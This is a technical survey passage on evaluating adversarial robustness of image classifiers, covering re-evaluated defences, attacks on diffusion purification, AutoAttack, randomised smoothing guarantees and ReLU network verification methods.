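The table gives accuracy under attack as first reported and after re-evaluation. Athalye and colleagues re-tested the first two defences, and Tramèr and colleagues re-tested the others. A limit of 0.031 is about 8/255.

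| Defence | Data and ℓ∞ limit | Reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Keeping only each layer's largest values, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble whose answers form an error-correcting code | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
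| Ensemble trained for diversity | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Blending the input with other pictures | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Adversarially trained detectors, one per class | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

The last two defences kept much of their accuracy. Blending's accuracy came from the underlying network, which had undergone a form of adversarial training and scored 42.5% without the defence. The paper on class-by-class detectors included a well-motivated adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold. But the attack was flawed because its objective rewarded raising the scores of all the wrong detectors, when fooling one was enough.

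### Purification with a diffusion model

DiffPure initially looked better than adversarial training. Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10, up to 5.4 points above the best adversarially trained models of the time. But an exact gradient has to pass through every denoising step, and storing all the steps takes more memory than a graphics processor usually has. The researchers therefore reconstructed the gradient by solving a second equation, which in practice gives only an approximation.

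Better attacks lowered DiffPure's score in stages. *ADBM* (2024) reports a fall from 71.29% to 51.13% under the procedure of *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), and to 45.83% under its own attack. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed exact gradients by recomputing each step when needed, which roughly doubled the time but kept memory use constant. Under their attack, DiffPure scored 42.75% on 510 CIFAR-10 pictures. On ImageNet, with one standard classifier, it scored 22%, where Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93%. The ImageNet test used only 100 pictures, so chance could move that result by about eight points either way.

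Du and colleagues also attacked the same purifier with BPDA, treating the purifier's output as equal to its input, and the purifier scored 86%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that this shortcut works on JPEG compression but fails here because a diffusion model substantially changes even a clean picture. An evaluator who knew only that BPDA had broken earlier defences could therefore have reported twice the robustness measured with exact gradients.

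Randomness also complicates testing. The purifier draws new noise on every run, so the same attacked picture may be labelled correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Du and colleagues averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications of each picture. Against the attack from *DiffAttack* (2023), they measured 61.57% accuracy, whereas that paper had reported 46.88%. Counting an attack as successful the first time a random run goes wrong can therefore make a defence look weaker than it is.

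But an attacker who can retry needs only one success. If a picture fools the system in 10% of runs, the chance that at least one of ten independent submissions succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that testing each picture once underestimates this risk. When Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected errors in earlier gradient code and counted repeated tries in *DiffBreak*, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies of a picture helped somewhat, but Kassis and colleagues defeated that too by spreading smooth changes across neighbouring pixels.

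The 42.75% and 17.19% figures measure different things. The lower figure matters more for a spam filter, where a sender can retry without limit, than for a system that blocks a user after one failure.

### What a sound evaluation needs

The threat model therefore has to come first, and for a randomised defence it should include the number of tries the attacker gets. Athalye and colleagues ask for a claim specific enough to test, such as 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. They reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because making each attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust.

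The evaluator then needs an adaptive attack, written after the defence is final and rewritten if the defence changes. Tramèr and colleagues advise keeping it as close as possible to plain gradient descent, because every added component can introduce an error. If the evaluator has several attacks, a picture counts as robust only if all of them fail on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on half the pictures and another succeeds on the other half. Each attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 50%, but the correct figure is zero.

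Some results are warning signs that the attack is not working:

- *An attack without limits fails on some pictures.* It should always succeed, since it can replace the picture altogether. The error-correcting ensemble still had nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. Its authors had presented the same curve as evidence of genuine robustness.
- *A much larger limit does not help the attacker.* Every change allowed under the smaller limit is still available.
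- *A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.* The longer search has probably got stuck.
- *A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.* Examples made on another network reduced thermometer encoding to 67%, while its inventors' white-box attack had left it at 80%.
- *Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.*

Evaluators should also keep adding steps to the attack until accuracy stops falling. If more steps make the defence look better, the search is faulty. These checks can reveal a bad test, but passing them does not prove that a test is good. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs as a sufficient test, although some defences mask their gradients without showing these signs.

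Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting a detector's detection rate together with how often it raises false alarms, ideally at a false alarm rate of 1%. The detection rate alone can be misleading, because a detector that rejects every input catches every attack.

### AutoAttack, and the trouble with a fixed battery

Writing a good adaptive attack takes skill, so researchers wanted a common minimum test that anyone could run. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced one, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It has no settings to adjust and counts a picture as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One uses the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same if a defence multiplies all its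 scores by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradients are masked.

AutoAttack exposes many weak defences with modest computation, and it made the scores on RobustBench comparable. Its results are still only upper bounds on a defence's robustness. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to assemble a set of attacks, then ran the set on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. For 29 of them, it gave a stronger evaluation than the best one known.

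Other gaps come from AutoAttack's assumptions about the defence. Tramèr and colleagues note that it does not apply directly to detectors. It has a version for randomised models, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) recounts cases where that version was weaker against purification than the standard one. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that give the network extra "dummy" classes. AutoAttack pushes a picture into a dummy class and records a success, but the defence maps that class back to the correct one. The picture is still classified correctly, so AutoAttack greatly overrates the defence's robustness.

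Tramèr and colleagues state an informal "no-free-lunch theorem": for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. This is a serious problem for test standards, because if a standard prescribes a fixed, public set of attacks, makers will adjust their products until they pass, even if they don't intend to cheat. Most inventors of the broken defences seem to have believed their own results. Similarly, in privacy research, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that defences against reconstructing training pictures looked better than they were because researchers tested them with fixed attacks.

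A fixed battery is still useful for rejecting products, because an adversarial example within the agreed limit is a counterexample that anyone can check. A pass shows only that the attacks in the battery, as they stood on the day of the test, did not find one. To learn more, a standards body would have to require that an independent team receive the weights, the code and enough time to design an attack on that particular product, and that a new attempt be made whenever the defence changes. Such work is slow and expensive. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a diffusion purifier that started from just 64 pictures took two days on two A100 graphics processors. Two competent teams may also reach different figures, which is a problem for certification if laboratories are expected to reproduce each other's results.

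Automation could reduce the work of testing defences. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could evaluate every defence thoroughly. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) has since tested whether language models can write attacks on published image defences. Success is easy to measure by counting the images that the defended model still classifies correctly. An agent that did this well could write a new attack for each product instead of rerunning a public list of attacks.

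## Guarantees from averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that does not depend on finding the strongest attack. A program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has the network classify each copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. It then uses that label's lead over the others to prove that no change to the picture below a certain size, called the radius, can alter the answer. Lecuyer and colleagues used this idea to train the first ImageNet classifier with such a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the label counts alone, and later work builds on their version.

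### From votes to a radius

Take any network f as the base classifier. To label a picture x, the program

1. makes many copies of x and adds independent Gaussian noise of width (standard deviation) σ to every colour value;
2. runs f on each copy and counts the labels;
3. returns the label with the most votes.

With infinitely many copies, this procedure defines a new classifier g, the smoothed classifier. Its answers are stable because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. Most of the noisy pictures that could come from x could also come from x + δ, so a small δ can change only a few votes.

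Let pA be the probability that f gives the winning label on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. So the radius grows with the noise level and the winning class's lead.

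Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. A first batch of 100 copies suggests the likely winner. A fresh batch, usually of 100,000, then gives a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence, and the program sets pB to 1 − pA, the most it could be. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the winner takes 90,300 of the 100,000 votes. The lower bound on pA is then about 0.9, pB is at most 0.1, and

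R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

If the winner took the same share of only 1,000 votes, the bound would drop to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.57.

Setting pB to 1 − pA is simple, but *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that it discards information when several labels share the vote. With pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.20, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18 at the same σ, while the shortcut gives none because the winning label has less than half the vote.

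### Why the radius holds

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and an attacker moves the picture from x to x + δ, which moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. All that is known about f is that it labels at least a share pA of the old cloud as A. In the worst case, f outputs A exactly where the old cloud is densest relative to the new one, so the move takes as many votes as possible from A. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two probability distributions apart, shows that no other arrangement is worse.

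When both clouds are Gaussian and equally wide, the ratio of their densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst possible f therefore divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. After the move, A's share of the vote is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which is more than half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA). In the example the boundary is 0.64 from x. A change of length 0.4 leaves A with at least 68% of the vote, and a change of 0.64 could bring it down to 50%.

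The classifier with the flat boundary is a possible f, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the votes alone, though a real network may still resist changes beyond R. The proof works for a network of any size or design, which is why smoothing could be applied to ImageNet when deterministic proofs, which depend on the network's internal computation, could not.

### A statistical guarantee for the voting procedure

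The theorem is exact, but its input is an estimate. At 99.9% confidence, the program has up to a 0.1% chance of reporting too large a radius for each picture. Over 10,000 test pictures, that means up to ten false guarantees on average.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which describes networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that even this error rate rules out smoothing wherever a guarantee must be absolute, and that reducing it takes many more copies. The first point is fair if "absolute" means no chance of error, but the second is too pessimistic. Cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million roughly doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the error rate. A more practical concern for an assessor is that the stated confidence assumes the maker ran the sampling once for each picture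 and reported the result. A maker who repeated the sampling and kept the best run for each picture would have a higher error rate than the stated one, so the assessor should draw fresh noise.

The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier g, not the base network f. If a company proves a radius for g but installs f alone because it is faster, a change much smaller than that radius may fool the installed system.

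Even a system that votes will use fewer noisy copies in daily operation than in the proof. Cohen and colleagues let their system abstain when the vote was too close to decide. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000, and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the guaranteed radius can push the vote close to even and make the system abstain often. The guarantee does not rule this out, and it could be a serious failure for a system that must always answer, such as a car's obstacle detector.

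### What the votes cost

On one graphics card of the time, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to compute the radius for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture. Predicting an ImageNet label from 100 copies, without computing a radius, took 0.15 seconds. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the tens or hundreds of thousands of copies per input impractical for large models that handle pictures and text, and studies how much the radius shrinks with fewer copies. Smoothing also works on text, where the noise has to change words or characters instead of colour values. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers inputs that combine pictures and text.

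The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n votes agree, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), which is less than 1, where α is the permitted error rate. At α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies, 3.8σ with 100,000 and 4.3σ with a million. Ten times as much computation therefore adds little more than half a σ. Adding more noise increases the maximum radius much faster, but it also hides the object.

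### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

An ordinary network does badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise of the same width. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) avoided this special training by putting a ready-made diffusion model in front of a ready-made classifier. The diffusion model cleaned up each noisy copy before the classifier labelled it. The theorem still applies because f can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

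The method uses parts similar to DiffPure's, but its guarantee comes from counting votes over many noisy copies. Carlini and colleagues first match the diffusion model's noise setting to σ by choosing the step at which σ² = (1 − α)/α, where α is now the diffusion model's own parameter, as in the DiffPure formula. They then denoise only once, because running the full chain of steps gave sharper pictures but added details that were not in the original, and the classifier did worse on them. A later deterministic sampler avoided this problem and did better than the single step, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model for each copy.

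The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the one listed.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Noise width σ in the 2022 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 1.0 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 1.0 |

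The samples were small, 500 images in 2019 and 1,000 in 2022, so chance could move the higher figures by three or four percentage points. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, an attacker can raise one colour value from 0 to the maximum of 255, or change a thousand values by 8 each.

No single system achieves every score in a column. With σ = 0.25, the 2022 system scores 71.1% at radius 0.5 but zero at 1.0, because with 10,000 copies the largest radius it can guarantee is 0.8. With σ = 1.0 it can guarantee larger radii, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures falls from 82.8% to 60% and its score at radius 0.5 falls to 50%. A buyer gets one noise setting and should ask for the scores at that setting.

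Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that σ need not be the same for every picture, as long as it stays constant within the guaranteed radius around each one. One smoothed network chooses σ, and a second classifies the picture using that σ. The first network has a radius within which its choice cannot change, and the second has a radius for its classification. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two error rates add up. With about 60% more computation, they report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over earlier methods on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

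*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) improves the classifier instead. The diffusion model estimates the noise with a slight error, so the cleaned pictures differ from those the classifier learned from. The training method searches for the noise that makes this error most harmful, much as PGD searches for a perturbation, and trains the classifier on the result. The researchers report higher certified accuracy than any previous method on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. Since the two 2025 methods change different parts of the system, a developer could try combining them.

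Hedayatnia and colleagues also report a record average certified radius, a measure that deserves less weight. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a useless classifier can achieve an arbitrarily high score. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10, and because noise never changes its answer, its certified radius on those pictures grows in proportion to σ. They also matched the best published average on CIFAR-10 with training that included discarding the hard pictures. A requirement should therefore specify certified accuracy at a stated radius.

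The largest claimed gains come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at nearly ten times the speed. At a radius of 3.0 in ℓ1 distance (the total size of the changes), it reports 81.0% on CIFAR-10, against 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. But unlike Cohen and colleagues' theorem, it relies on a local linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of the noise. An assessor should ask for a proven bound on the approximation's error before accepting these figures as guarantees.

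### Why the guarantee is weak pixel by pixel

Many requirements limit the change to each colour value, which is an ℓ∞ limit. If every one of d values changes by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees only R/√d per value. The radius of 0.64 from the example becomes

- 0.64/√3,072 ≈ 0.0116, or about 3/255, on CIFAR-10;
- 0.64/√150,528 ≈ 0.0017, or about 0.4/255, on ImageNet.

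The ImageNet figure is less than one step of an 8-bit colour value. To guarantee the customary 4/255 on ImageNet, the ℓ2 radius would have to be about 6.1. The whole range from black to white is 1, but σ would have to be 1.6 even if all 100,000 noisy copies were classified the same way, and 4.7 if 90% were.

On CIFAR-10, a limit of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Carlini and colleagues report a best certified accuracy of 36.4% at a radius of 1.0, and the same system's certified accuracy can be no higher at 1.74. The record-holding adversarially trained network keeps 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. These are different networks, and 75.3% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but the gap shows how much robustness smoothing leaves unproved at the usual limit.

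Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other distances, and this was true for ℓ1 distance. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used uniform noise to certify 60% of ImageNet at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 39% at 4.0. For ℓ∞ distance, that paper and two others from 2020 proved that changing the noise does not remove the difficulty.

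In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered noise drawn independently for each of an input's d values, and a base classifier that depends only on the sum of those values. The sum of many independent noises is close to Gaussian whatever their individual distributions, so the choice of noise hardly matters, and the ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Within a broad family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, no member beats the Gaussian by more than a constant factor when d is large. With uniform noise, the radius shrinks faster, like 1/d.

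Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of independence in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. For a guarantee to hold for every possible base classifier, the noise distribution must stay nearly the same after any allowed change. The allowed changes form a cube whose corners are ε√d from the centre, so the noise must be wide in a great many directions. The variance of the noise must therefore grow in proportion to d for 99% of the colour values. ImageNet images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so the same guarantee per value needs noise about seven times as wide.

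Larger pictures tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels repeat much information. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 48 and 64 pixels a side, widened the noise in proportion, and got similar accuracy curves for all three sizes. But averaging each seven-by-seven block of pixels reduces the noise sevenfold and turns an ImageNet picture into a thumbnail 32 pixels a side, so the extra noise cancels most of the benefit of the extra resolution. At the small limit of 2/255, their best CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 62.6%.

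The result of Yang and colleagues is the most general because it allows the noise to vary in any way from picture to picture, so it also covers the variable σ of Sun, Mao and Vechev. Any method that uses only the probability of the winning label is limited to an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d, unless the noise is so heavy that distant pictures become hard to tell apart. The proof is for two classes. The limit also applies to current methods for many classes, because they treat the top two separately, but a method that used all the classes together might exceed it.

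The ℓ2 guarantee does not have this problem. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound on the ℓ2 radius that contains the factor 1/√d. For Gaussian noise, the other factor is about σ√d, the length of a typical noise vector, so the √d terms cancel and the bound does not depend on d when σ is fixed.

Blum and colleagues suggested reducing the number of dimensions before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) does this by projecting the picture onto the directions in which natural images vary most. Changes in the discarded directions have no effect, however large, which enlarges the guaranteed region. The benefit depends on the attack, though, because the projection can leave a change that brightens every pixel equally almost intact.

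The other way around the limit is to use more information about the network than its votes. Yang and colleagues point to a method by Dvijotham and colleagues that gets larger radii by computing many more statistics of the base classifier, but is about 100 times slower than counting votes.

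## Proving that no allowed change alters the answer

Randomised smoothing uses only a network's predictions on noisy copies of an input, whereas a verifier uses the network's weights to try to prove a stated property or find an input that violates it. The verifier's guarantee covers the network itself rather than a noisy version, has no sampling error, and applies directly to an ℓ∞ limit. But computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

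### The verification problem

A classifier picks the class with the highest score. If c is the correct class and sᵢ is the score of class i, the margin on an altered picture x′ is

m(x′) = min over i ≠ c of [ s_c(x′) − sᵢ(x′) ].

No allowed change alters the answer if and only if m(x′) is positive for every x′ in the perturbation set. A verifier usually checks one rival class at a time. The difference between two scores is a weighted sum of the last layer's values, so the verifier can add it to the network as a new final layer with a single output f. With ten classes, the verifier must prove that the minimum of f is positive for each of the nine rivals.

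An attack such as PGD evaluates f at particular points, so the lowest value it finds is an upper bound on the minimum. A verifier computes a lower bound. If the lower bound is above zero, it proves the property. If the lower bound is negative and the attack has found only positive values, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. A method that only computes a lower bound can be sound, but it is incomplete, because it may fail to prove a true property when the bound is too loose.

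### Why exact answers are hard

Researchers developed most of these methods for networks that use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values. If z is positive, the neuron is active and passes z on. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

If the set of active neurons is fixed, those neurons copy their sums and the rest output zero, so the network reduces to one linear formula. The inputs that produce that set form a region with flat sides. Because f is linear on each such region, the network is called piecewise linear. Finding the minimum of f on one region is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

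The difficulty is the number of regions. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, about 10⁹⁰. Many of them never occur. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of order n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. For five inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, that limit is still around 10²⁰.

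A program might avoid checking the regions one by one, but probably not in every case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that deciding whether some input violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

Their argument turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula such as

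(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

The encoding uses 1 for true and 0 for false, so "not X" becomes 1 − x. A clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The three clause values sum to 3 exactly when the whole formula is true.

But a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues added neurons that were supposed to keep every input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that these neurons let every value between 0 and 1 through, and they repaired the proof. They also gave a version with a single hidden layer, whose output is

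y(x) = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

with one term in the left-hand sum for each variable and one in the right-hand sum for each clause. Two ReLUs are enough to compute each |xᵢ − ½|. With n variables between 0 and 1, y can never exceed n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The formula above has four variables, so the target is 2. Making X₁ and X₂ true and the others false gives y = 2. Making all four false gives 1, because the clause "X₀ or X₁ or X₂" fails. Setting every input to ½ gives 0.

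Let f = n/2 − y, and let the perturbation set be all inputs within ½ of the point (½, …, ½). Then f is positive on the whole set exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that settled every problem of this kind quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

An outsider can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but nobody knows how to guarantee a short proof that no counterexample exists. Proving the property is "coNP-hard", and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this holds even for a network with one hidden layer and one output, on any input region that isn't flat. Froese and colleagues add that listing all the network's linear regions is close to the best possible general method, under the common assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

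*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no complete verifier can be fast for every starting network, even on average over a little random noise added to every weight. The hardness therefore does not depend on finely tuned weights that training would never produce. The proof builds hard networks from formulas in which either all clauses can be true together or at least a tenth of them must fail. The gap between the outputs in these two cases grows with the number of clauses. The total effect of the noise grows at the same rate, but at a noise level of 1/2,048 it stays smaller than the gap, so the noise almost never changes the correct verdict. The theorem covers the worst starting networks, so trained networks may still usually be easier to verify.

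Trained networks are easier to verify when the perturbation set is small, because many neurons then stay active or stay inactive for every input in the set. To identify these neurons, a verifier needs bounds on every neuron's weighted input sum.

### Interval bounds

A tiny network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to compare the methods:

f(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

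When x is negative, both ReLUs output zero and f is 0.25. When x is positive, f is 0.25 + 2x − x = 0.25 + x. The true minimum is therefore 0.25, so the property "f is positive" holds.

The simplest method replaces each value in the network with an interval and passes the intervals forward, layer by layer. To find the lowest possible weighted sum, the program takes the lowest value wherever the weight is positive and the highest wherever it is negative. Here 2x lies between −2 and 2, so ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. This gives

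f ≥ 0.25 + 0 − 1 = −0.75.

The bound is correct but does not prove that f is positive. It combines ReLU(2x) = 0, which requires x to be zero or less, with ReLU(x) = 1, which requires x to be 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs. In a deep network this error builds up from layer to layer.

How much a method loses depends on the network as well as on the function it computes. The formula 0.25 + ReLU(x) computes the same function as the example but uses only one ReLU, and interval bounds on it give exactly 0.25.

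### Linear relaxation

A tighter method tracks how each neuron's output depends on its input. Suppose the program has already bounded a neuron's sum z between l and u. If l is at least zero, the neuron outputs z, and if u is at most zero, it outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable and needs no approximation.

The neuron is unstable when l is negative and u is positive. Its graph then runs flat along the axis from the point (l, 0) to the origin and rises from there to (u, u). A straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) closes the shape into a triangle. Linear relaxation lets the output y be any point in the triangle:

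y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last of these constraints is the upper line of the triangle. The triangle contains every true value of the neuron, so the minimum over the triangles cannot be higher than the true minimum. All the constraints are linear, so a standard solver can compute the minimum over the triangles.

In the example, the upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2, and the lower edges for ReLU(2x) are 0 and 2x. Together they give

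f ≥ 0.25 + max(0, 2x) − (x + 1)/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 0, where it equals −0.25. This is better than −0.75 but still not a proof. At x = 0 the triangle allows ReLU(x) to be 0.5, although its true value there is 0.

Solving a linear program for every neuron takes too long in a large network. Bound propagation, used in methods called CROWN and DeepPoly, keeps only one line below each unstable neuron, αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. Starting from the output, the program replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this one layer at a time until it reaches the input and has a linear function a·x + c that lies below f everywhere. For an ℓ∞ limit of ε around a picture x₀, the minimum of that function is

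a·x₀ + c − ε·Σ|aᵢ|.

For the example, this procedure gives f ≥ −0.25 + (2α − 0.5)x, and the minimum of the right-hand side is −0.25 − |2α − 0.5|. With α = 1 the bound is −1.75, which is worse than the interval bound. With α = 0 it is −0.75. The best slope, α = ¼, gives −0.25, the same bound as the full triangles.

The program also needs l and u for every neuron before it can draw any triangle. It finds them with the same procedure, treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output. A loose bound in an early layer therefore makes the triangles in later layers wider.

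*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) compares the methods by the functions each can handle exactly when the network can be designed freely. Every convex piecewise linear function of one input can be written as a network on which the triangle and DeepPoly relaxations are exact. For some of these functions, no network makes interval bounds exact.

### Zonotopes and star sets

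Other verifiers track the set of all values a layer can produce. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments, each scaled by a number between −1 and 1. Several neurons can share the same scaling number, so the zonotope captures how their values move together. In the usual zonotope relaxation of a ReLU, the lower line is parallel to the upper line, so both have slope u/(u − l). For ReLU(2x) the slope is ½, and the bound in the example is again −0.75. A star set also has a centre and directions, but any linear constraints may restrict the scaling numbers, so it can describe any bounded flat-sided shape. A verifier can compute the exact set of outputs by cutting a star set in two wherever a neuron switches between inactive and active. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tools CORA and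 PyRAT use zonotopes, while nnenum and NNV use star sets. When a property fails, NNV can construct the complete set of inputs that violate it.

### Mixed-integer encoding

To get an exact answer, a program can give each unstable neuron a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These constraints force y = z if a = 1 and y = 0 if a = 0. The result is a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can work on it. Sälzer and Lange point out that the encoding needs finite bounds on every neuron, which in general exist only if the specification limits every input.

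If the solver allows fractional values of a, the constraints on z and y describe exactly the triangle from the linear relaxation. In the example, the relaxed minimum of −0.25 occurs at x = 0 with a = ½ for ReLU(x), so that neuron is neither on nor off. The solver then has to try a = 0 and a = 1 separately. Tighter values of l and u shrink the triangle and bring the relaxed answer closer to the true one.

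### Branch and bound

Specialised verifiers apply this case distinction directly to the neurons. The method, known as branch and bound, works as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on f for the whole problem. If it is positive, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems. In one of them z ≥ 0 and the neuron is active, and in the other z < 0 and it is inactive.
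3. Compute a lower bound for each subproblem. Discard those with a positive bound and split the rest again.
4. Stop with a proof when no subproblem is left, or with a counterexample if an input turns up that violates the property.

In the example, splitting the neuron ReLU(x) means cutting the input range at x = 0. On the active side, x and 2x are both at least zero, so f = 0.25 + x, which is at least 0.25. On the inactive side, both neurons output zero, so f = 0.25. Both bounds are positive, so a single split is enough to complete the proof, which linear relaxation could not do at any slope.

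| Method | Lower bound on f (true minimum 0.25) |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.75 |
| Zonotope | −0.75 |
| Triangles, or one lower line with the best slope | −0.25 |
| One split, then exact bounds on both sides | 0.25 |

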